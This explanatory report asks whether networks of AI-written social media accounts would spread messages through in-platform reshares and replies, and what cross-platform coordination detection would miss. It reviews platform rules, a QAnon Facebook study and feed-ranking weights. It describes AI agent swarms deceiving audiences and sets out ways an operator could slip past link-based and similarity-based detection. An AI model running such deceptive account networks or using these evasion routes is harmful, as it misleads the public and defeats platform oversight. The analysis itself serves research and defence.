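# Would networks of AI-written accounts spread their messages by resharing inside one platform, and what would cross-platform detection miss?

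## The question and the terms it depends on

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion that hides who is behind it. On social media, one organisation usually controls a set of accounts that pose as ordinary people, local news outlets or campaign groups. Governments run such operations, and so do firms that sell the service to clients. For years, each account needed a person to write for it or a script that pasted the same text repeatedly. A language model, a program that generates text on request, can now write for hundreds of accounts and give each one its own voice.

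A post can influence people only if they see it, so an operator has to spread posts as well as write them. An operator can spread posts inside the platform by having accounts reshare, like and reply to them. An operator can also fill posts with links that send readers to a website or video elsewhere. The question is whether networks of AI-written accounts would rely on resharing and replying, and whether the methods researchers use to find coordinated accounts across several platforms would then miss them.

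In an invented example, a firm accepts money to turn a city against a planned tram line. It opens 200 accounts on one platform, gives each a name, a face and a job, and has a language model write all their posts. One account, supposedly a nurse's, complains that the building works will block the road to the hospital. Over the next few hours, forty of the other accounts reshare the complaint and thirty reply to it. A few of the replies disagree politely, so that the thread looks to residents like a real argument among neighbours. An investigator who looks for accounts that keep posting the same web addresses would miss this network, because none of its accounts ever posts a link.

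### What the platforms forbid

Facebook and Twitter have defined "information operations" differently. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, described them in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* as coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate. A year earlier, Twitter, now X, had used the term for manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026). The tram firm would fall outside Twitter's definition unless a state had hired it. This report uses "influence operation" for activity that meets either definition.

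Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", introduced it in July 2018 and has rewritten the definition several times since. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the rule that Facebook's parent company, Meta, applies to its platforms, currently defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people. The coordinated kind is a more sophisticated form in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta writes in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it acts on deceptive behaviour and coordination, whatever the message and whether the operators are foreign or domestic.

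X's *Authenticity* (2025) is more detailed. It bans "coordinated inauthentic activity that artificially influences conversations or disrupts X". Its examples include running several accounts that engage with the same posts or boost a hashtag, using one's own accounts to amplify one another, and agreeing with other people to exchange likes, replies or reposts. The tram network would break most of these rules.

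On Facebook the same network would break the rules mainly because the 200 residents do not exist. Earlier versions of Meta's rule also banned deceiving users about how popular content was. The current rule covers deception about the identity or origin of an audience, or of the entity behind an account. It no longer mentions popularity, although Meta's advertising standard on *inauthentic behavior* still does. Rogers and Righetti (2025) conclude in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that because Meta has narrowed its definition, some activity that once counted as coordinated inauthentic behaviour can stay on the platform.

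These differences affect what platforms remove. Google and Twitter both took down parts of Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Reddit recognised the material as low-quality and one-sided but did not consider it a violation of its rules. A definition that belongs to no single company is safer for comparing platforms, so this report uses "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" to mean accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are independent. Including independence covers deception about popularity, which Meta's current list leaves out, because accounts that falsely appear independent make a message look more popular than it is.

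### Accounts, reshares and links

An AI-written account is a social media account whose posts or replies come mainly from a language model, whoever runs it. The term is deliberately broad, covering the tram firm's nurse as well as the account of a shopkeeper who has a model write the daily special and an account that openly labels itself as a bot. It does not imply deceit, and X, for example, forbids automated accounts only if they don't comply with its developer policy.

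The term also leaves open how much a human decides. *Malicious AI swarm*, a phrase now common in this literature, is much narrower. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) reserves it for sets of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, work with minimal human oversight, and can deploy across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) also distinguishes swarms from human operators who use generative AI to manage many accounts. It ranks AI-enabled influence systems on four levels, and at the highest level the agents revise a campaign's intermediate objectives themselves.

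The tram network could sit almost anywhere on such a ladder, and a forecast about "AI-written networks" needs different evidence depending on where the network sits. If an employee of the firm decides each morning who reshares what, and the model only supplies the wording, then the employee chooses how the network spreads its messages. If the agents plan for themselves, their method depends on how language models behave when given a goal and a set of actions to choose from.

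A reshare passes on an existing post with the platform's own function, which X calls a repost (formerly a retweet), Facebook a share and Telegram a forward. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) describes resharing as forwarding a message to the resharer's own followers. An external link is a web address in a post that leads off the platform, such as the address of a YouTube video in a Facebook post. The address of another Facebook post would not count. In-platform amplification is the broader term for raising a message's visibility without external links, through reshares, replies, likes, hashtags or new posts.

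A post can contain both a reshare and a link. Kim and Kim (2022), in *The Information Ecosystem of Conspiracy Theory*, studied Facebook pages and groups that promoted QAnon, a far-right American conspiracy theory about a supposed cabal of child traffickers. In their example, a page reshares another page's post, which links to CNN, and adds a link to a Fox News article. The resulting post draws on Facebook and two outside sites. Their "internal source" category covers any Facebook address in a post, including photos, videos and references to accounts as well as reshares.

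### Coordination and deception

Accounts can coordinate without being inauthentic, though the two often occur together. For example, a singer's fans might agree, in a group that anyone can read, to post the same hashtag at eight o'clock on the evening an album comes out. Thousands of accounts would then post it in the same minute, and each would belong to the person it appears to belong to. X expressly allows people to coordinate authentically for or against a cause.

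In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and cancel later, which inflated the expected attendance and contributed to an embarrassing number of empty seats. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security called the effort tactical and sophisticated but said the company would not have treated it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and no attempt to mislead Facebook's users.

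One person might secretly run thirty accounts, each posing as a different resident of the city. If one account discusses football in the morning and another discusses school meals at night, their activity doesn't look coordinated, but the accounts are still deceptive because the residents don't exist. The accounts become coordinated as well as deceptive when their owner uses all thirty to post about the tram. Having several accounts is not an offence in itself, and X permits up to ten for different purposes, including pseudonymous ones alongside a personal account. It becomes a problem when the accounts pose as independent voices on the same subject.

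A false name doesn't prove bad intent either. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of people who hid their identities to escape government surveillance while taking part online in the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011. They treat harm as separate from authenticity, and class this as inauthentic but largely harmless coordination. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, drop the word "inauthentic" from their central term and describe accounts that someone orchestrates to make content more visible and deceive audiences.

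Researchers often measure coordination by unusual similarity between accounts, such as how often two accounts retweeted the same posts. The singer's fans may score as high on this measure as the tram firm does. A high score also doesn't show that software is at work, since Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination and automation as separate properties and note that human trolls coordinate too. An investigator who has found a coordinated group still has to establish whether its members are who they appear to be and, separately, whether a model writes their posts.

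### Three senses of staying on the platform

People who say a campaign "stays on the platform" may mean that its content originates there, that accounts reshare its content there, or that it has no presence anywhere else. A campaign can have any one of these features without the other two.

Doppelganger, a Russian operation that Meta first reported in 2022, is close to a case of native content alone. By late 2024 it was running ads on Meta's platforms that were images with a little overlaid text and no link to an outside website. It built no audience that might have reshared the ads. According to Meta, it tried to place its content on as many platforms and services as possible, so the campaign was not confined to one platform.

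A campaign that only reshares can still span two platforms. For example, a network with accounts on both Facebook and Telegram might only reshare newspapers' own posts, including those that link to the papers' websites, so that all its substance comes from outside. A campaign can also stay on one platform without resharing anything. An operator's accounts might exist only on Facebook and each write a new sentence or two above a link to a newspaper article. That campaign also takes all its substance from elsewhere.

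The tram network has all three features at once, so it is a slightly misleading guide to what a detector would miss. Cross-platform detection means finding coordinated accounts by comparing activity on two or more platforms. While the firm works on only one platform, there is nothing on a second platform to compare, and links in its posts would not change that. The lack of links starts to matter when the firm opens another 200 accounts on a second platform and stages the same quarrel there. An investigator then needs a clue other than a shared web address to connect the two groups of accounts.

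### The argument in four claims

Kim and Kim ended their study by warning that strategies aimed only at content from suspicious outside sources may not be enough. Applying this warning to AI-written accounts gives an argument with four claims.

1. QAnon on Facebook grew on in-platform material. A growing reliance on Facebook's own content, along with signs that this content helped the movement to spread, would count for the claim, while the same shift among pages on unrelated subjects would suggest a change in Facebook and count against it.

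2. Networks of AI-written accounts would amplify their messages in the same way. Simulations and exposed operations in which such accounts mainly reshare and answer one another would support this, and operations that keep steering readers to outside websites would tell against it.

3. Cross-platform detection depends on shared links. The claim gains support if the existing methods fail once researchers remove the links from the data, and loses it if some method can match accounts on different platforms by their wording, images or timing.

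4. Cross-platform detection would therefore miss these networks. The most direct evidence would come from running the detectors on a known network that is active on several platforms and posts no links, where failure would count for the claim and success against it.

The second claim extends the first by a fairly distant analogy. Kim and Kim selected pages and groups because they repeatedly used QAnon's slogans, not because anything showed that a single operator controlled them. A movement of believers and a hired firm may both reshare posts within Facebook, but for different reasons, and a firm can change its method when the client or the platform's rules change. The second claim therefore needs its own evidence, even if the first is entirely right.

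The fourth claim depends on both the second and the third, and it applies only to comparison between platforms. Co-link detection, which flags accounts that post the same web addresses unusually often, has no shared links to find in the tram case. Two other methods can run inside a single platform. Co-reshare detection flags accounts that reshare the same posts unusually often, and text-similarity detection flags accounts whose own posts are unusually alike in wording or meaning. Forty accounts that keep resharing the same nurse give co-reshare detection plenty of data.

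## What the QAnon study on Facebook measured

The first claim, that QAnon on Facebook grew on material from within the platform, rests almost entirely on Kim and Kim's data. They asked where pages and groups promoting QAnon got their material, and whether some kinds of material got more attention than others. Their data run from 1 November 2017, a few days after someone signing as Q first posted on the message board 4chan, to 30 November 2020, about four weeks after the American presidential election. In that time, 2,070 public pages and 743 public groups published 117,553 posts containing QAnon terms.

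### Finding the pages and groups

Kim and Kim used CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public Facebook content that Facebook owned and has since closed. It tracked over 7 million influential pages, groups and verified accounts, but far from all of Facebook. They drew up two lists of search terms. The core list had 14 terms that QAnon followers use among themselves, such as "qdrop" and "wwg1wga", short for "where we go one, we go all". The extended list added 26 terms that also circulate more widely, such as "deepstate", "pizzagate" and "savethechildren", for a total of 40. Kim and Kim included a page or group if it had published at least five matching posts and used at least five different terms from the extended list, including at least one core term. These thresholds exclude a newspaper that only occasionally reports on QAnon.

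Kim and Kim collected the data in three rounds. In the first, they downloaded every English post that CrowdTangle found for the terms and applied the thresholds. In the second, they looked up the accounts behind the Facebook addresses in those posts, asked CrowdTangle to retrieve the ones it did not yet track, and applied the thresholds again. The third round repeated the second and found only one new account, so they stopped. They also reviewed by hand 39 pages and groups that had qualified only on "qanon" and four phrases about child protection and trafficking. They removed 38 of these because they were genuine human rights or anti-trafficking communities that had mentioned QAnon to deny a connection or express concern.

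The term "QAnon communities" describes this collection only loosely. Kim and Kim looked at the 200 pages and groups with the most QAnon posts and found that 46 were no longer accessible. Of the other 154, they classed 51 as supporters of politicians or journalists and only 18 as conspiracy theory groups. The rest included self-described news outlets, general discussion forums and a few spiritual groups. Much of the material therefore comes from people who mixed QAnon slogans into something else, often support for Donald Trump.

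### What counts as an internal source

Kim and Kim treated each web address in a post as a sign of where its material came from. In their example, page A adds a Fox News link when it reshares a post containing a CNN link and a video stored on Facebook. CrowdTangle therefore lists three addresses for A's post, which counts as using both an internal source (the video) and external sources (the two articles). Page A did not have to add the CNN link, because it came with the reshared post.

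The Facebook address in this example belongs to the video. If page A had uploaded its own video and reshared nothing, its post would still have used an internal source, because any address on facebook.com, fb.com or fb.watch counts as one. The category therefore combines resharing someone else's post with uploading one's own picture or video, which an operator would plan quite differently. Kim and Kim give no separate figure for reshares.

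Every other address counted as external, including Instagram addresses, even though Facebook owned Instagram. Kim and Kim followed shortened links to their destinations, then sorted some of the external addresses into three categories: 11 other social media services, 529 news sites and 889 sites with low credibility. The social media list did not include Gab and BitChute, two alternative platforms among the 20 most common destinations.

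### The trend from 2017 to 2020

The table gives the average percentage of a page's or group's QAnon posts that used each kind of source.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active pages and groups | 524 | 1,464 | 1,804 | 2,714 |
| Internal sources | 30.0% | 37.2% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| External sources | 74.4% | 65.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| Other social media | 40.6% | 32.1% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
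| News sites | 6.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Low-credibility sites | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Facebook videos | 21.8% | 22.0% | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| YouTube videos | 21.8% | 16.7% | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The shares of internal and external sources add up to more than 100% because one post can use both, as page A's does. Posts without an address lower the sum because they count in neither row. Over the whole period, about 9% of posts in the average page or group had no address. If that also held in 2020, about 12% of posts used both kinds of source that year.

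Even in 2020, external sources were slightly more common than internal ones. Kim and Kim write that the pages and groups "disconnected themselves from the ecosystem outside the platform". That is too strong, because more than half of the average page's posts that year still contained an outside link. Most of the decline came from links to other social media. Posts with YouTube videos became less than half as common, while posts with videos stored on Facebook rose by about five percentage points. Some of the shift may be just a change in where people stored their videos.

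The percentages are averages across pages and groups, so a page with four posts counts as much as one with four hundred. That matters most for 2017, when the data cover only November and December and the average active page or group published four QAnon posts. More than four-fifths of the pages and groups published their first QAnon post after 2017. Kim and Kim compared each year's active accounts as separate samples, which can't show whether old pages changed their habits or new pages arrived with different ones.

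### Which posts people shared

Kim and Kim then asked whether posts with internal sources attracted more shares, and reported the results as incidence rate ratios. Each ratio divides the number of shares expected for a post with a given kind of source by the number expected for a similar post without it, so 2 means twice as many shares and 0.5 means half as many. The comparison holds the model's other factors constant. These are the other kinds of source, the number of followers, the month, the presence of photos or videos, and whether a page or a group published the post.

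They estimated the ratios from 107,392 posts with at least one address, using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary widely from post to post. The regression gives a coefficient *b* for each kind of source, and the ratio is *e* to the power of *b*. For internal sources, *b* was 0.482, so the ratio was 1.62.

| Kind of source | Ratio for shares | 95% confidence interval |
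|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1.62 | 1.19 to 2.21 |
| News sites | 1.59 | 1.12 to 2.27 |
| Other social media | 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.69 |

Posts with an internal source received about 62% more shares than comparable posts without one, and posts that linked to another social media service received about 48% fewer. Posts with internal sources also received 1.84 times as many comments, but there was no clear difference in reactions such as likes. When Kim and Kim repeated the analysis with a Poisson model, which they consider less suitable for these data, the share ratio for internal sources rose from about 1.62 to 2.84, and the ratio for other social media fell from about 0.52 to 0.38. The ratio for news sites fell to 1.44, with an interval that just included 1. The direction of the results for internal sources and other social media seems reliable, but their size depends on the model.

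In a simpler model that grouped all external sources together, posts with an external source received about 39% fewer shares than posts without one (a ratio of 0.61, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.82). In the main model, however, posts with news links received about as many shares as posts with internal sources, even though news links also lead off Facebook. Kim and Kim suggest that links to other social media may have sent readers away before they could share anything, but they had no data to test this.

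They also say they are not claiming a causal relationship. A page might, for instance, pick pictures that had already done well on Facebook. Its posts would then collect more shares because the pictures were good, and the same pictures might have done just as well if they had come from somewhere else.

### Did in-platform sharing drive the growth?

The timing gives little support to the idea that sharing inside Facebook drove QAnon's growth there. Multiplying the number of active pages and groups by their average number of posts gives about 20,600 QAnon posts in 2018, 23,600 in 2019 and 71,200 in the first eleven months of 2020. The use of internal sources rose by 7.5 percentage points from 2018 to 2019, when the volume of posts grew by about 15%, but by only 5.3 points from 2019 to 2020, when the volume tripled.

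The 2020 surge seems to have been particular to QAnon. Kim and Kim counted Facebook posts containing 13 other search terms, from "gun control" and "flat earth" to "basketball", and the count didn't rise steadily through the year for any of them. Posts containing "Covid-19" and "social distancing" rose sharply early in 2020 and then fell back.

The shift towards internal sources was much less specific to QAnon. Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views*, had already applied the same coding to 2,328 pages and groups that discussed vaccines. (Soojong Kim led both studies, with different co-authors.) Between 2012 and 2020, internal sources rose from an average of 9.5% to 44.4% of posts among opponents of vaccination and from 8.0% to 55.7% among supporters. External sources declined on both sides. Here too, Facebook's own video gained share,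 rising from 26.0% to 66.9% of video posts among supporters who posted videos. Posts that linked to other social media received 55% fewer shares, close to the QAnon figure.

People who promote vaccination have no obvious reason to copy QAnon's methods. A change in Facebook itself, or in how people generally used it, explains the shared trend more simply. Kim and Kim accept that the shift may have been platform-wide, but warn against attributing it entirely to Facebook's policies. Pages and groups on both sides of the climate debate showed the same rise, while those supporting Black Lives Matter or its countermovements did not, so the change did not affect every subject equally. The Black Lives Matter exception matters a good deal to the argument, but the support for it is thin. Kim and Kim cite only a talk by Soojong Kim, *Mapping the Ecosystem of Disinformation on Social Media* (2021), which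 Stanford's Cyber Policy Center announced as an introduction to ongoing research.

Facebook's recommendations may also have helped QAnon groups grow. Taipei Times (2020) reported that Facebook encouraged Erin Gallagher, an expert on social media extremism, to join a QAnon group soon after she had joined one opposed to lockdowns. According to the same report, Facebook's internal research in 2016, before QAnon existed, found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. A group can grow this way without anyone resharing its posts. Kim and Kim mention recommendation algorithms and the pull of Facebook's huge user base as possible causes of the shift, but label both ideas speculation.

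### What the sample leaves out

Kim and Kim found some of their accounts by following Facebook addresses, which may favour accounts with many ties inside Facebook and so inflate the figures for internal sources. They reply that they retrieved all the matching posts of each account they found, including posts that no other page had shared, and that they are more interested in change over time than in comparing the two kinds of source. Their focus on change answers most of this concern, because a constant bias would raise every year's figure without altering the trend. It would not help if well-connected accounts made up a growing part of the sample. Nobody outside Facebook has a full list of pages and groups to check the sample against.

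Deleted pages are a more serious gap. Facebook began a crackdown on QAnon in August 2020 and in October announced that it would try to remove the movement altogether. BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh, cited by the British anti-extremism organisation HOPE not hate, reported that 80% of the groups and pages he was monitoring disappeared within 24 hours. Kim and Kim started collecting data on 24 December. Deleting a page also removes its old posts, so even their figures for 2018 mainly describe accounts that survived until the end of 2020. These accounts may have been more cautious or used fewer slogans than the deleted ones, and it is hard to say how that would affect the balance of sources.

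The sample also leaves out private groups. An internal Facebook investigation found thousands of QAnon groups and pages with millions of members and followers, and most of the groups were private, according to NBC News' *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show*. There was also more public material than the sample included. NewsGuard's *Special Report*, produced with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation in London, counted over 1,000 Facebook posts a day with QAnon-related terms from April to September 2020. That is more than 180,000 in six months, well above Kim and Kim's total for three years, although Kim and Kim used stricter thresholds.

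Kim and Kim did not test whether anyone coordinated these pages and groups or ran them under false identities. At least one network of Facebook pages and groups was suspicious. ISD's *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022) reports that it had ties to people in Vietnam and appeared to use QAnon content to attract real American users. ISD speculated that the network meant to sell the pages and groups once they were big enough. The network apparently wrote nothing of its own. According to the full case study, *Conspiracy Clickbait Study 1*, it copied articles from sites such as Gateway Pundit onto web domains it controlled outside Facebook.

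### QAnon beyond Facebook

QAnon was already moving between platforms before most of the pages in Kim and Kim's data took it up. *Tracing Normiefication* (De Zeeuw, Hagen and colleagues, 2020) follows the theory's first year. It incubated on 4chan, then spread quickly to larger platforms, above all YouTube and Reddit. News organisations began to cover it only when it appeared offline, at a Trump rally in Florida, and their coverage briefly increased activity on the other platforms. De Zeeuw and Gekker (2023) argue that belief in the theory changed as it spread. Users on 4chan suspected a hoax or a role-playing game from the first thread, while followers on later platforms increasingly treated Q's messages as scripture. Some influencers on YouTube and Instagram saw a chance to make money from the messages.

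Links helped carry the theory onto Reddit. The boards where Q posted delete their threads after a while, so followers built websites to archive the messages, and most of them read Q there. In *The Gospel According to Q*, Papasavva, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2021) searched an archive of Reddit from November 2017 to April 2020 for links to these sites or to Q's original messages, and found them in 712 submissions and 6,344 comments. A few enthusiasts posted most of the links, and one user shared over a thousand, more than six times as many as the next.

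Those 7,000 or so links are few compared with the roughly 1.3 million posts and comments in the two largest QAnon forums on Reddit. Papasavva and colleagues conclude that the community made a "fairly minimal effort" to spread outwards through links of this kind. They did not count links to YouTube or news sites in the same way, so the total number of outward links was certainly larger. Reddit too had both outside links and a great deal of internal discussion.

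Bans pushed followers on to other sites. Reddit banned the two forums in March and September 2018, and many followers regrouped on Voat, a similar site with looser rules. When Voat closed in December 2020, some moved to Poal, another such site. *Waiting for Q* (2023) found that the user base shrank with each ban. Facebook groups prepared for bans too. The Guardian's *Down the rabbit hole* reported that after Facebook removed five pages, six groups and 20 profiles in spring 2020, some groups replaced "Q" in their names with "17", its place in the alphabet, and others posted links to back-up accounts elsewhere. These links served to keep a community together if Facebook deleted it, but a count of information sources does not distinguish this use from others.

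The Italian branch of the movement gives the fullest picture of such ties. For *Disinformation as Infrastructure* (2022), Pasquetto, Olivieri and colleagues observed it over eleven months in 2020. They kept weekly diaries of activity on Facebook, Twitter and Telegram, coded Telegram conversations, and analysed 29,056 tweets and retweets from ten prominent accounts. They found that a few influencers had built a system spanning several platforms, messaging apps and their own websites. It included databases that automatically collected and translated American QAnon material, and chatbots that helped maintain the system. Followers could use it but had no say in how it worked.

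Many popular Italian QAnon pages on Facebook deliberately avoided describing themselves as QAnon. Automated searches tended to miss them, so Pasquetto and colleagues found them by following influencers. Kim and Kim's thresholds would have trouble identifying such pages even in English. The Italian influencers often used pseudonyms and claimed expertise they lacked, for example as special forces agents. This behavior is closer to an influence operation than anything Kim and Kim report, and it depended heavily on moving people and material between platforms. But Pasquetto and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always tell who was misleading others and who sincerely believed.

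Facebook users were still sharing outside links later on. After Elon Musk took over Twitter, Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, found at least 1,153 posts in right-wing Facebook groups that linked to one QAnon-supporting show on the video site Rumble. The posts all dated from November and December of the same year, and often the same few users had shared them.

### A falling share of a growing total

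Kim and Kim cite the Italian study by Pasquetto and colleagues and see no conflict with their own. Kim and Kim measured a decline over several years, while the Italian study described active ties during part of one year. Outside sources can decline for years and still matter at the end, and Kim and Kim say their findings do not negate the importance of information flowing between platforms.

The Facebook pages and groups published roughly 1,000 QAnon posts a month in late 2017 and 6,500 a month in 2020. If the average percentages hold approximately for posts as a whole, the number containing an outside source rose from about 800 a month to about 3,400, even though the proportion fell.

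The first claim therefore needs narrower wording. Among public, English-language pages and groups that repeatedly used QAnon terms and were still on Facebook at the end of 2020, the average proportion of posts with Facebook material rose from 30% to 50%. These posts were shared more than comparable posts without such material. We don't know how many of them were reshares or whether they helped QAnon grow.

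## What an operator gains from reshares, replies and links

A post can reach an account's followers, and the platform's software can also show it to strangers. A new fake account has hardly any followers, so it depends on strangers. How much an operator gains from a reshare, a reply or a link therefore depends on how each platform selects posts to show people who don't follow the account. The platforms have changed those rules a good deal since Kim and Kim collected their data in 2020.

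### How X ranks posts

X is the easiest platform to examine because it publishes much of the code behind For You, its default feed. In August 2026 it also released the model configuration, the filters and details of the core ranking system, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what happens in that version when a user opens the feed. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from a global pool. For each candidate, a model makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, such as the probability that they will like the post, reply to it or report it. X multiplies each prediction *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

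score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

After some adjustments, the 50 best posts go through a last round of checks, and the user sees 35 of them. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, lists the weights, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's own address | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 each |
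| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

If the model predicts a 1% chance that a user will reply, that adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the score. A 5% chance that the user will open a link adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The highest weight is for copying the address of the post on X, which doesn't involve outside links. Some actions have high weights partly because they are rare.

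The weights apply to predictions, so thirty replies from the tram firm's accounts would not add thirty times five points. The replies would help only if they changed the model's estimate of what the next reader will do, and the formula does not show whether they would. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* similarly argued that scores under an earlier formula affected reach through a feedback loop with users, and that only the company could measure the result.

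### Forty accounts and one complaint

One of the adjustments matters a great deal to a network that reshares. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 unless it is an original post from an account the user follows, so reposts and replies from followed accounts get the same discount as posts from strangers.

Reposts are even less effective at reaching strangers. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, describes a version from after 24 November 2026. Mick says that if a user does not follow an account, For You accepts only that account's original posts, so a repost can appear there only for followers of the account that made it. In the tram example, forty accounts reshare the nurse's complaint. If their only followers are the firm's other accounts, nobody in the city sees the complaint through those reshares.

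Likes would probably help the firm more, despite their low weight. X tests new original posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by placing them around sixteenth in strangers' feeds. The test lasts for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and early likes help decide which new post gets that spot. Mick also reports that a post's first like and its 32nd like each give it another way to reach strangers. Forty accounts can easily supply both, but this would fail if X discounted likes from accounts it suspected.

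Heavy resharing could even become a handicap. X has built, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes. Under that rule, the nurse's post, with forty reshares, would need more than 570 likes to avoid the cut.

Replies have a different use, because residents who open the thread see them. Here too X favours real acquaintances. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported in July that X had begun to rank replies from followed accounts higher, which would push the invented neighbours' replies down. X also puts 30-day labels on replies that it classes as hasty spam, gibberish or "llm slop", meaning AI-written filler, but it now exempts people answering someone who replied to them. The nurse could use that exemption to answer all thirty fake neighbours, though X presumably meant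 it for real conversations.

A quarrel may also help the complaint itself spread. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found the feed's ranking counts outrage as interest.

The firm could also skip the resharing and have every account write its own complaint. When one author has several posts among the candidates, X reduces the second post to 62.5% of its score, the third to about 44%, and later ones to no less than 25%. Forty accounts with one post each avoid that reduction. A later step penalises posts that are too similar to one another, but a language model can give each complaint different wording and a different grievance. When people had to write every post, resharing was the easy way to keep forty accounts busy. A model makes it almost as easy to produce forty original posts, which reach more people on X than reshares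 do.

### Links on X

How X treats outside links is less clear. After the first code release of 2026, Social Media Today, a trade publication, advised users to avoid them, saying X still penalised their reach. But the weights Foreground Digital lists include no penalty for containing a link.

A link can hold a post back even without such a penalty. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, argued in October 2025 that the browser window covered the post, so readers forgot to like it or reply and X lost its signal that the post was good. That fits the weights, which are small for opening a link and much larger for what a reader might do by staying. The 70% cut that X has built but not switched on would also apply to strangers' posts with far more link clicks than usual.

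All these numbers may soon be out of date. Between August and the version Mick read, the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" fell from −43.2 to −55.72. In October, Elon Musk announced changes that would make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

### What people see on Facebook

Meta does not publish Facebook's ranking code in this way, but it describes a similar procedure, in which software gathers the available posts, predicts how a user will respond to each and orders them by a score. Its latest figures on what Americans see in their feeds, in the *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), cover April to June 2026 and leave out advertisements.

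| Where the post came from | Share of all views | Views of posts with an outside link, as a share of all views |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 20.2% | 0.3% |
| Groups the user had joined | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Pages and public profiles the user followed | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| Recommendations from unconnected sources | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Other | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | 1.1% |

Posts without an outside link received 98.9% of views. The few links people saw came mostly from pages they followed. About one in thirty views of posts from followed pages and profiles was of a post with a link. Recommended posts are a new account's best chance of reaching strangers, and only about one in two hundred views of those was of a post with a link.

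Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) attributed just under 13% of views to posts with links. By the end of 2024 that share had fallen to 2.1%, according to Social Media Today, which also reported that Meta had given links lower priority as it moved away from news.

These percentages do not measure how much reach a post loses by including a link, because if people rarely post links, posts with links will get few views even when the ranking treats every post alike. However, there is some direct evidence that Meta discourages links. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Meta was testing a limit of two link posts a month for some pages and professional profiles that did not pay for a subscription.

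Posts that get a tiny percentage of Facebook's views can still reach a lot of people. Posts linking to YouTube reached an estimated 141.5 million American accounts in the second quarter of 2026, and posts linking to the fundraising site GoFundMe reached 97.8 million.

Meta's figures can't be used to measure how many views reshares add. According to the companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, the company credits every view of a reshared post to the original. If the nurse's complaint reached 10,000 people through other accounts' reshares, Meta would credit all 10,000 views to her post.

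### TikTok and Telegram

Reach on TikTok depends even less on followers. *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020) lists likes, shares, comments and follows among the platform's signals, and gives finishing a long video as an example of a strong one. TikTok said that an account's follower count and earlier successes are not direct factors, although popular accounts do get more views. A new account can therefore reach strangers with its first video if early viewers watch to the end. Reposting mainly shows a video to the reposter's own contacts. Web addresses in captions are not clickable, so people who want visitors usually put a link in their profile.

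Telegram works in nearly the opposite way, because subscribers receive a channel's messages in order and no ranked feed shows them strangers' posts. A message spreads when someone forwards it to another channel or group. A copy forwarded from a public channel normally shows the channel's name and links back to it, so each forward can recruit new subscribers. Reactions and replies make a message look popular to people already reading it but don't spread it further. An outside link doesn't reduce a message's reach, since there is no ranking to lower. Telegram also suggests similar channels based on overlapping subscribers, so an operator has a reason to add fake subscribers too.

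### What reshares did on Facebook in 2020

The best evidence on resharing comes from Facebook during the 2020 American election, when the feed worked differently than it does now. In its 2021 report, Meta said that 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends, and people had a good chance of seeing a reshare by a real friend.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing reshares. Working with Meta, they randomly assigned consenting American users to either their ordinary feed or one with no reshared posts for three months. People without reshares saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less overall, opened fewer partisan news stories, and knew less about the news at the end. But the researchers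 found no significant effect on political polarisation or any individual political attitude they measured.

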